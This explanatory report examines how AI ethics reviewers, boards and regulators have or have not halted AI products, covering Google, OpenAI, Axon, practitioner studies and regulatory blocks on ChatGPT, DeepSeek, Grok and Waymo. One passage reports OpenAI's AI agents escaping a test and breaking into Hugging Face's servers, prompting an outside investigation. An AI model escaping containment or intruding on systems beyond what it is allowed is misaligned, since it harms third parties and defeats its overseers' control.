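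In this case, product leaders could object to a research paper shortly before publication and get an order to withdraw it, but Gebru's group had no comparable power over their products. An ethics researcher who saw this happen would have good reason to soften the next warning or not write it down, which would leave no record of an objection.

### Google's weapons pledge

A company can also keep its reviewers and change the rules they apply. In 2018, after employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI Principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. For the company's reviewers, the list was close to a legal ban, because once they recognised a proposal as a weapon they didn't have to weigh its benefits.

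Google removed the list in February 2025. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, and says it will consider whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks.

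No review body is known to have opposed the change and lost, and it is unclear whether the old pledge was blocking any particular product. But a reviewer who wants to reject a weapon now has to argue that its risks are too great, probably against a colleague who can cite national security. The executives didn't need to overrule anyone to make this change. If the ban had been in a statute, they would have had to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

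### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

OpenAI's board of directors had far more formal power than any ethics board. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. Many people had seen the dispute as a fight over safety that the cautious side lost. The two explanations may overlap. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who can't rely on such information have a safety-related reason to distrust the chief executive, even if no particular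 model worries them.

The directors hadn't ordered OpenAI to stop or delay a product, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout. They used their strongest formal power, but couldn't make the result last because the staff could threaten to leave and the investors controlled money the company needed. A future board that wanted to stop a valuable model would face the same staff and investors. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a release, but it would also need employees willing to carry out its order.

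### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI at the end of July 2026, less than a year after joining. She had studied ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and it has named no replacement. OpenAI said several research teams share its AI ethics work and no single owner or team is responsible for it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the *Financial Times*.

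The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) describes her exit as one of several prominent departures within weeks. Kanchwala also lists Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, another senior safety leader, among those who left that year. No public evidence links these exits to OpenAI releasing a product against someone's advice. Still, when several teams share responsibility for ethics, it is harder to say who should have objected.

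OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, was more contentious. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reported on 1 October that they had allegedly passed information to an outside AI safety organisation, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. None of the three is known to have had a veto over releases.

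In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

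OpenAI gives a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a "breach of trust" but gave few details. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak and still punish it more severely when the leaker is inconvenient.

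METR had published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals didn't prevent that investigation. The researchers are more worried about the next investigation. They wrote that OpenAI's comments about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it. If they are right about the effect on staff, it will be hard to detect because people will keep their objections to themselves.

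### Products released against an objection

Most of these cases involve the loss of a team, a job or a rule. Only a few involve people warning about an identifiable product as part of their work.

| Product | Warning on record | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic photo cropping, Twitter | Team's study found bias, 2021 | Withdrew most of it |
| Bing Image Creator, Microsoft | Team's memo about harm to artists | Released it; disputes that it ignored the memo |
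| Face recognition on body cameras, Axon | Board's report, 2019 | Held it back, then began a field trial in 2025 |
| Taser drone, Axon | Board majority opposed a pilot, 2022 | Announced a broader plan, then halted it |
| Early GPT-4 in Bing, India | None, because nobody asked the board | Tested it on users; the board approved later |
| Large language models, Google | Research paper on their risks, 2020 | Kept using them |
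| Adult mode, OpenAI | Unanimous opposition from the council, 2026 | Kept working on it, then postponed it indefinitely |

Bing Image Creator comes closest to being a product released despite a recorded objection. But the team had proposed safeguards and may not have wanted to stop the launch altogether, and the claim that Microsoft ignored the proposals comes from employees Platformer didn't name. Google's language models fit less well because Gebru's paper wasn't a ruling on whether to launch a product. Axon's trial went ahead despite Friedman's criticism, but he had left the board more than three years earlier.

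There is less public evidence of companies overriding their ethics reviewers than the number of scandals would suggest, but it probably understates how often this happens. An internal objection usually becomes public only if someone leaks it, resigns over it or loses a job, and an employee who is overruled and stays has good reason to keep quiet.

Advisers formally voted or unanimously advised against a product in two cases, at Axon in 2022 and OpenAI in 2026. Both times the chief executive had already committed himself to the idea and the advisers failed to change his mind, but the product still didn't reach the public. The further pressure needed to stop it came from critics who joined the resigning members at Axon, and from engineers, staff and investors at OpenAI. An advisory board seems to matter most when it gives such people a reason to act.

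A board member can do that by resigning in public, but only once. When Axon returned to face recognition, the nine members who had resigned over the drones could criticise the trial in the newspapers, but only as outsiders.

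## What practitioners report in interviews, surveys and experiments

Employees who are overruled about a product and keep their jobs seldom talk to journalists, but some talk to researchers who promise not to name them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review by Wesley Deng and eight colleagues, covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In these studies, researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in companies.

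More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI. The product team often sets the timetable and budget, which leaves too little time for more than a superficial check for bias. Managers often resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups tend to do even less of this work because they are struggling to survive.

This is a count of papers, so it doesn't show how many companies have the problem, and many of the papers probably describe the same few large American employers. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. Microsoft would have little reason to want a finding that technology companies neglect this work, so the tie is more of a concern for the review's favorable findings about companies.

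Ethical review has become more formal. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist staff, internal audits and risk checks before release. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously than before. But extra staff and checks will halt more projects only if someone acts on what they find.

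### Who decides on a launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Stanford HAI's report that managers had declined requests to delay a launch is based on this study.

The interviewees said that product managers held the power, since they controlled the staff, money and time needed for a fix. Few people openly opposed the ethics workers. Product teams were usually friendly but said they had to launch. Senior executives set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to let an ethics team interfere with a launch.

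Objections were more likely to succeed when they came early. Ethics workers who saw a product at the design stage could change its direction, while those who saw it after engineers had trained the model caused a scramble before the deadline. This fits the vetoes reported at Google, Microsoft and IBM, most of which concerned work that had barely begun.

The burden of proof also fell on whoever wanted to slow things down. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unrestricted than by restricting it. He never saw any that was strong enough, so the company carried on as before.

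When an ethics worker recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers sometimes asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the company had set a threshold.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who didn't work on ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said small teams couldn't audit every product. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny and informal, but a team that product managers haven't heard of is unlikely to stop many of their products.

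Raising an objection could also be risky. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products, without the seniority or protection to do it safely. Other interviewees thought this pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI at work or were adding it to products. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards that senior leaders have set, rather than gatekeepers, who decide whether a product ships. Some at larger companies assumed that other teams were handling responsible AI. One said he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tools he used. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products.

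Both accounts can be true. A product manager may control what engineers do next week but be unable to move a date that an executive has promised to investors. Suppose the responsible AI team at the invented video-meeting company tells the product manager that the face-reading scores are less accurate for older employees. The manager assumes that the lawyers or the ethics team would have blocked the feature if the problem were serious, so he files the result and keeps to the schedule. The ethics team thinks he has decided to go ahead, and he thinks they have approved. The product ships without anyone overruling an objection, which may be one reason recorded cases of overruling are so rare.

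### Measuring harm without deciding what to do about it

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States for their paper *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly served other businesses.

These ethics workers had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix may remove a feature or delay a release, while measuring doesn't interfere with the product team's goals. One team got a fairness score built into the software its company used to compare versions of a product. Engineers could then see the score, but getting them to act on it was harder.

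An applied scientist who had three months to reduce the harms of a major product before launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had detailed ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. The scientist also described a dispute over a generative AI product, in which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team considered the ability to handle them too exciting to lose, so it kept that ability and accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system. Those limits were a condition on use, which would count as a halt only in the mildest sense.

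Formal procedures did help, though. At companies with an established review, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave those that would take longer for later versions. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked flattering data.

Some ethics workers didn't want to make the final decision. They thought they should supply accurate information and let product managers weigh it against cost and usefulness. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises but still thought product managers should decide.

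Many interviewees also admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions. This makes halts hard to count, because even the person who raised an objection may not know whether it stopped anything.

### How ethics staff borrow the force of law

Half of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed took guidance from legal and policy staff or chose their work according to regulatory risk. These interviewees had found that a product team could dismiss a possible harm as speculative but would pay attention to a possible lawsuit. If an ethics worker connected a concern to a current or expected law and a lawyer confirmed the connection, the worker's request became a legal requirement. One interviewee said a single lawyer's confirmation would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

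Deng and colleagues report the same tactic in their review of the wider literature. Practitioners cite regulation to persuade their companies to invest in responsible AI, and even laws that aren't yet in force can work. The tactic works particularly well in companies with an established legal or compliance department. The review cites six studies for its main claim about regulation, including the one by Ali and colleagues. It doesn't cite *Minimum Viable Ethics*, so that paper adds separate support.

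This influence has drawbacks. A product manager on an ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was virtually no way to get a fairness problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would badly hurt the product. Another interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team switched to compliance. Explanations and user control then received fewer resources, and the interviewee felt that the team was now serving the company instead of its users.

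A responsible AI team that prevails mostly by citing the law will tend to stop the same products as the compliance team and let through harmful ones that the law allows. It would probably have let Google Cloud's credit-scoring deal through. Such a team may still be useful, because it can find legal problems that a lawyer without technical training would miss.

Ethics workers could also present a problem as poor product quality, for example by arguing that a chatbot that invents facts will lose customers. This argument worked less well when the problem affected only a small group of users, because fixing it barely changed sales. Ethics workers briefly gained much more control during a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election. During one such period, an engineer developed a way to identify sensitive content, and the work grew into a lasting project. Some problems with generative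 AI that made the news had been known inside the companies before release, but nobody had prioritized them.

Regulation may also be weaker than the ethics workers think. Deng and colleagues discuss studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it, so the testing remained improvised. This resembles symbolic compliance. The law had led companies to write a requirement, which is much less than making them withdraw an unfair product.

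Ahlawat and colleagues also chose not to recruit legal or policy staff. Their account of the lawyer who can overrule any executive comes only from a colleague who would like to have that power. A lawyer might have described times when she agreed to a more lenient reading.

### The call for a veto

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 worked on it outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release. Most interviewees said their organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

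When Rakova and colleagues asked about an ideal future, most interviewees imagined a compulsory responsible AI review before the release of new features. The call for a veto came from a later workshop at a machine learning conference, where thirteen groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups concluded that the company should first ask whether an AI system was appropriate at all, and stop work if it was not. They wanted many people to have the power to stop work, from employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members, and they wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop.

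Workshop participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they included academics, government staff and campaigners as well as people from industry. Their proposal is therefore weak evidence of what practitioners in general want, especially since some later interviewees preferred to advise.

A veto at many levels would also stop more harmless products. If five bodies each held a veto and each independently blocked 5% of harmless products by mistake, about 77% of those products (0.95⁵) would get past all five, and the company would lose the other 23%. Letting someone reverse mistaken vetoes could reduce this loss, but the workshop groups had ruled that out.

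Later studies suggest that companies have moved further towards requiring review than towards giving reviewers a veto. Few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a system in which an initial assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Most either said there was no formal ethics process or contrasted ethics with the checks for privacy and security. The following year, Ahlawat and colleagues described companies with several checkpoints and named approvers. Deng and colleagues discuss a 2024 study of "algorithm review boards" by Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, which uses the committees that approve medical research as a model. They conclude that such boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the main development work.

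### A process that staff ignored

Even a well-designed review may fail if engineers don't take part. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw this happen at one technology organisation in 2023. They observed meetings and working sessions for about 22 hours and interviewed both the governance team and data scientists.

The data scientists largely ignored the templates, training and step-by-step instructions that the governance team had put a lot of effort into. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and people treated it as less pressing than client deadlines. One data scientist used a design template to trace her data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk assessment template only if she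 had to. Another team filled it in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

The developer's answer suggests making the assessment a requirement for launch. This may not be enough, as the example of the team that filled in its form afterwards shows. A team can complete a compulsory form without any effect on the product, unless someone reads the form before release and can block the release.

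The data scientist who filled in only the part she needed had much the same priorities as practitioners in the *Engaged AI Governance* workshop, who rated technical documentation low when turning AI Act duties into engineering work. Engineers who think a document is for somebody else will probably leave it until last, when the product is hardest to change.

Nahar and colleagues studied only one organisation and were not allowed to record, so their account depends on their notes. They also missed the informal conversations in which staff may have discussed harms. Their study is still some of the better evidence available because they watched what staff did and didn't rely only on staff's memories.

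### What "fourteen times more likely" measures

Smith and colleagues report in the summary of their survey that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. The figure refers only to those practices, not to how many bad products good leadership stops.

Smith and colleagues asked 303 people in product-related jobs which conditions existed at their workplace and which of eight practices they had adopted. Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, compared with respondents whose company had no such policy. This estimate adjusts for company size and industry.

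Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people with a policy, or a chance of about 43%, which is nearly nine times as high. If 20% tested without a policy, the same odds ratio would raise the figure to 78%, which is only about four times as high.

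The odds ratio of 14.44 also isn't for any of the conditions named in the summary. The highest odds ratios were 4.42 for leadership commitment and 7.06 for principles. Only about 43 of the 303 respondents reported any adversarial testing, so the 14.44 estimate is based on few people. A company that worries about AI may both write a policy and test its systems, in which case the policy didn't cause the testing.

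Adversarial testing doesn't halt a project either, because a team can find a dangerous flaw and release the product anyway. The eight practices in the survey didn't include delaying or cancelling a product. Smith and colleagues mention delays elsewhere, as an example of something product managers can't realistically do without organisational support.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received $4 each. Just under half described themselves as product managers. The others included people in product marketing and design, and some may have used a chatbot for their own work without building an AI product.

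The survey is more useful as a picture of ordinary practice. About 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like. Nearly half had taken steps to protect private data, while a quarter had audited an AI tool. A person can often protect data alone and cheaply. Practitioners have also dealt with regulation longest in this area, so the difference fits the idea that the law shapes what they pay attention to.

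This newer study supports the older finding that companies reward people for shipping. But it changes the view of the product manager, whom ethics workers had seen as the person who could stop a launch.

### Experiments on developers' choices

Interviews and surveys depend on what people say about themselves. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so there is very little evidence about which arrangements change what people do.

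In an older experiment on software in general, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*) gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing. The code had no observable effect on these participants' decisions compared with those of a control group.

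This result is evidence that publishing principles alone will not lead developers to refuse harmful work. It is weaker evidence about ethics boards, because no participant had to defend a decision to a reviewer who could reject it. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and 168 participants may be too few to detect a small effect.

Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write stories about how a machine learning system might cause harm, and tested them with 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates of responsible AI. In one story, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee who depends on it is trapped inside for hours. Practitioners who read surprising stories like this spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

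So the indifference that Nahar and colleagues saw at the technology organisation can change. But the experiment measured attention and reflection, and a practitioner who spots more harms still has to persuade someone to delay the product. A more direct test would randomly assign projects to reviewers who can only advise or to reviewers who can halt them, and compare how many projects the company stops or changes. Technology companies already run randomised tests on versions of their products, so they have the skills to do this, though they may not want to publish the result.

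### People missing from the studies

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Of those who agreed, four refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, and some participants wanted to check the notes before the researchers used them.

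It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But employees who saw a company suppress a serious warning may be the least free to describe it. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been laid off, which could have made them both more candid and more bitter.

Most of the evidence is Western. Only nine of the 161 studies in one review included participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the American share of papers, about 80% and 38%, but the United States comes first either way. National differences could matter a good deal. American ethics workers who depend on a friendly product manager have no equivalent of Germany's works councils, which give employees a formal voice in management. Some German practitioners linked their companies'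 ethical practices to that tradition.

Research is also lacking inside the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for studies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed of work and the stakes may create different pressures. Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan.

For a comparison of ethics and compliance, the most damaging gap is that researchers have mostly interviewed only one side.

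| Study | Participants | Legal or compliance staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners at 19 organisations | 3 in legal roles |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics workers | None mentioned |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 ethics workers at 8 companies | None, by design |
| Nahar and colleagues, company study | Governance team and data scientists at one organisation | Governance team only |
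| Smith and colleagues | 25 product managers interviewed, 303 people surveyed | None interviewed |

The research also includes few executives. Deng and colleagues do cover a 2024 survey by Bughin on responsible AI guidelines, in which more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe reported that their companies struggled to put the guidelines into practice. But Deng and colleagues don't report whether the executives had ever rejected a reviewer's advice.

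The belief that compliance staff can stop projects that ethics staff cannot therefore comes largely from ethics staff. They notice when a lawyer blocks a product, but they may never hear about a meeting in which the lawyer gives way. Waldman's interviews with privacy staff suggest that such meetings happen but don't show how often.

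## AI products withheld or withdrawn on legal grounds

Ethics staff believe that lawyers can stop products that ethics staff can't. Regulators' orders test this belief better than interviews do, because an authority that halts a product usually publishes the date, the legal ground and what the company has to do next. Launches that a company delays on its own lawyers' advice are harder to study, because outsiders learn only the reason the company chooses to give.

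### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the breach also affected subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

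The breach probably prompted the order, but the main grounds predated it. OpenAI hadn't told people that it was training its models on their data, and the authority saw no legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT also got some facts about people wrong, and it had no age filter although OpenAI meant it for users over 13, as Garante Privacy (2024) recounted in a later decision. The order came 120 days after ChatGPT's launch.

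OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter. It asked for a meeting within four days. On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the order on terms set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of the nine conditions by 30 April. It had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object to that use, let them correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.

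ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. OpenAI made many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so Italy's order also affected users in other countries. But OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model or remove the data it had already used.

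Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban on ChatGPT with producing an age verification system within weeks, which slightly overstates the result. For ChatGPT to return, users only had to state their age, and a child could give a false one. The authority gave OpenAI until the end of September to start introducing proper checks.

In November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run a public information campaign, another of the nine conditions. OpenAI had opened an Irish company in February 2024, which under the GDPR normally makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court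 of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, and held that Italy had no power to judge the company, so it did not clear OpenAI of the violations.

### A longer and leakier block on DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and how they trained the model, and gave them 20 days to answer, according to Garante Privacy (2025). They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, that European law did not apply to them and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

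In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Garante Privacy objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a specific legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek stored the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU. Unlike the ChatGPT order, the DeepSeek order was "definitive" and listed no conditions for a return. It was still in force in March 2026.

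Italy's block on DeepSeek was easy to get round. Longo reported at the time, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, that people who had already installed the app could keep using it and that the website still worked. DeepSeek had also published the files of its main models, so an Italian company could run one on its own computers without sending any data to China.

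Regulators in Ireland and Belgium also requested information around the same time, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, and the Netherlands banned it from government devices.

OpenAI and DeepSeek faced the same authority and much the same complaints. OpenAI wanted European customers enough to negotiate, and its product was back within a month. DeepSeek denied that the law applied, so there was nothing to negotiate. The two cases suggest, though they can't prove, that how long this kind of halt lasts depends heavily on how much the company wants the market.

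### Stopping the training while the product stays on sale

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta and X for most of the EU because both have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has stopped both companies from using data but left their products on the market.

In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries on 6 June. Eight days later, after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission but no order or fine, Meta agreed to pause the plan across the European Economic Area.

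Meta started training on the posts on 27 May 2025, after a pause of 347 days. By then the DPC had obtained an opinion from Europe's data protection authorities on how privacy law applies to AI models. Meta had improved its notices and its objection form, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output. It still used the posts of anyone who didn't object, although noyb's main demand had been that Meta ask people for permission first. Cross-Border Data Forum's conclusion that the new conditions bore little resemblance to the original plan therefore seems too strong. A few days before the training began, a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, and the judges refused.

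X had already started training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the Irish High Court in August 2024. It was the first time a lead regulator had used its power to seek an urgent court order against an AI system. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the posts and made that commitment permanent in September.

The promise covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so this may not be the strongest of the four results. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok, so X had evidently not given up the practice. Grok stayed available throughout.

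### Blocks over Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and X displayed the results publicly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, both under rules on unlawful online content.

By then, X had limited some image requests to paying subscribers, which critics called a way to charge for abuse. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. Journalists found that Grok still produced some of these images, so both governments seem to have accepted X's promise before the problem was fully solved.

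Regulators in larger markets were slower to use their strongest powers. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission followed two weeks later, but neither took Grok offline while it investigated. California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that Grok's maker, xAI, stop producing the images. Because so many authorities acted at once, it is hard to say which of them persuaded X to restrict photo editing. The restriction was milder than either national block, but it applied to users everywhere.

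### American orders that arrive after the product has gone

In the United States, the FTC has tended to halt AI products late. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The software often matched the wrong person, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl.

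The FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of a face recognition system without reasonable safeguards was unfair to consumers. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a consent order that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the system's photographs and any models built from them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, around the time that a Reuters investigation exposed it, so the ban only prevented a restart. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban expired.

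Orders to delete a model take away what a company built with data it shouldn't have had, on the same logic as orders to give up earnings. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models trained on customers' pictures. In 2022 it made the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

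A company ordered to delete a model can usually train a replacement on lawful data. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a model that didn't use its customers' photos. Replacing a large language model would be far more expensive, since training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and this may make regulators more reluctant to order its deletion.

The FTC can also lift a ban without any change to the product. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that wrote customer reviews. The agency, under new leadership, set that order aside in December 2025.

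### Permits and export controls

In California, a driverless car company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can test without a driver, and another before it can offer the service to the public. The department can change or suspend either permit.

On 5 November 2026, three cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

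The speed is less impressive because Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones on 18 May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo made corrections then. So the department had allowed the cars back onto freeways after a fix that did not work. This time Waymo has to show that its corrections work before the restriction ends.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. Waymo therefore can't gather evidence by running empty cars on freeways, although it can presumably test there with a human driver at the wheel. Its cars still operate on city streets.

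Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, where California's order doesn't apply. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Federal law didn't require this wider pause. But if a Waymo car had hit a road worker in Phoenix the following week, the company would have had trouble explaining why it had kept using freeways there.

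Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, never recovered from the suspension of its California permits. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended the permits 22 days later, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the service in December 2024. A paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a driver. The suspension was formally temporary, but Cruise was losing a great deal of money at the time and needed to expand.

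The California DMV has since gained more targeted penalties through rules it announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars enter an area closed off by emergency services may face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to Automotive Fleet. Officials may act sooner if they can bar a company from freeways alone instead of shutting down its whole operation.

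Export controls can also keep a product off the market, because they bar a company from supplying a controlled product to certain users without the government's permission. The US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. The models returned on 1 July. The order intervened much more directly in the company's business than a fine would have, and the government did not have to prove in court that anyone had been harmed.

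### Launches that Google, Meta and Apple held back

Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in most of the world that May, but not in the EU, where it planned to launch in mid-June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then said publicly that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. Google postponed the EU launch by about a month.

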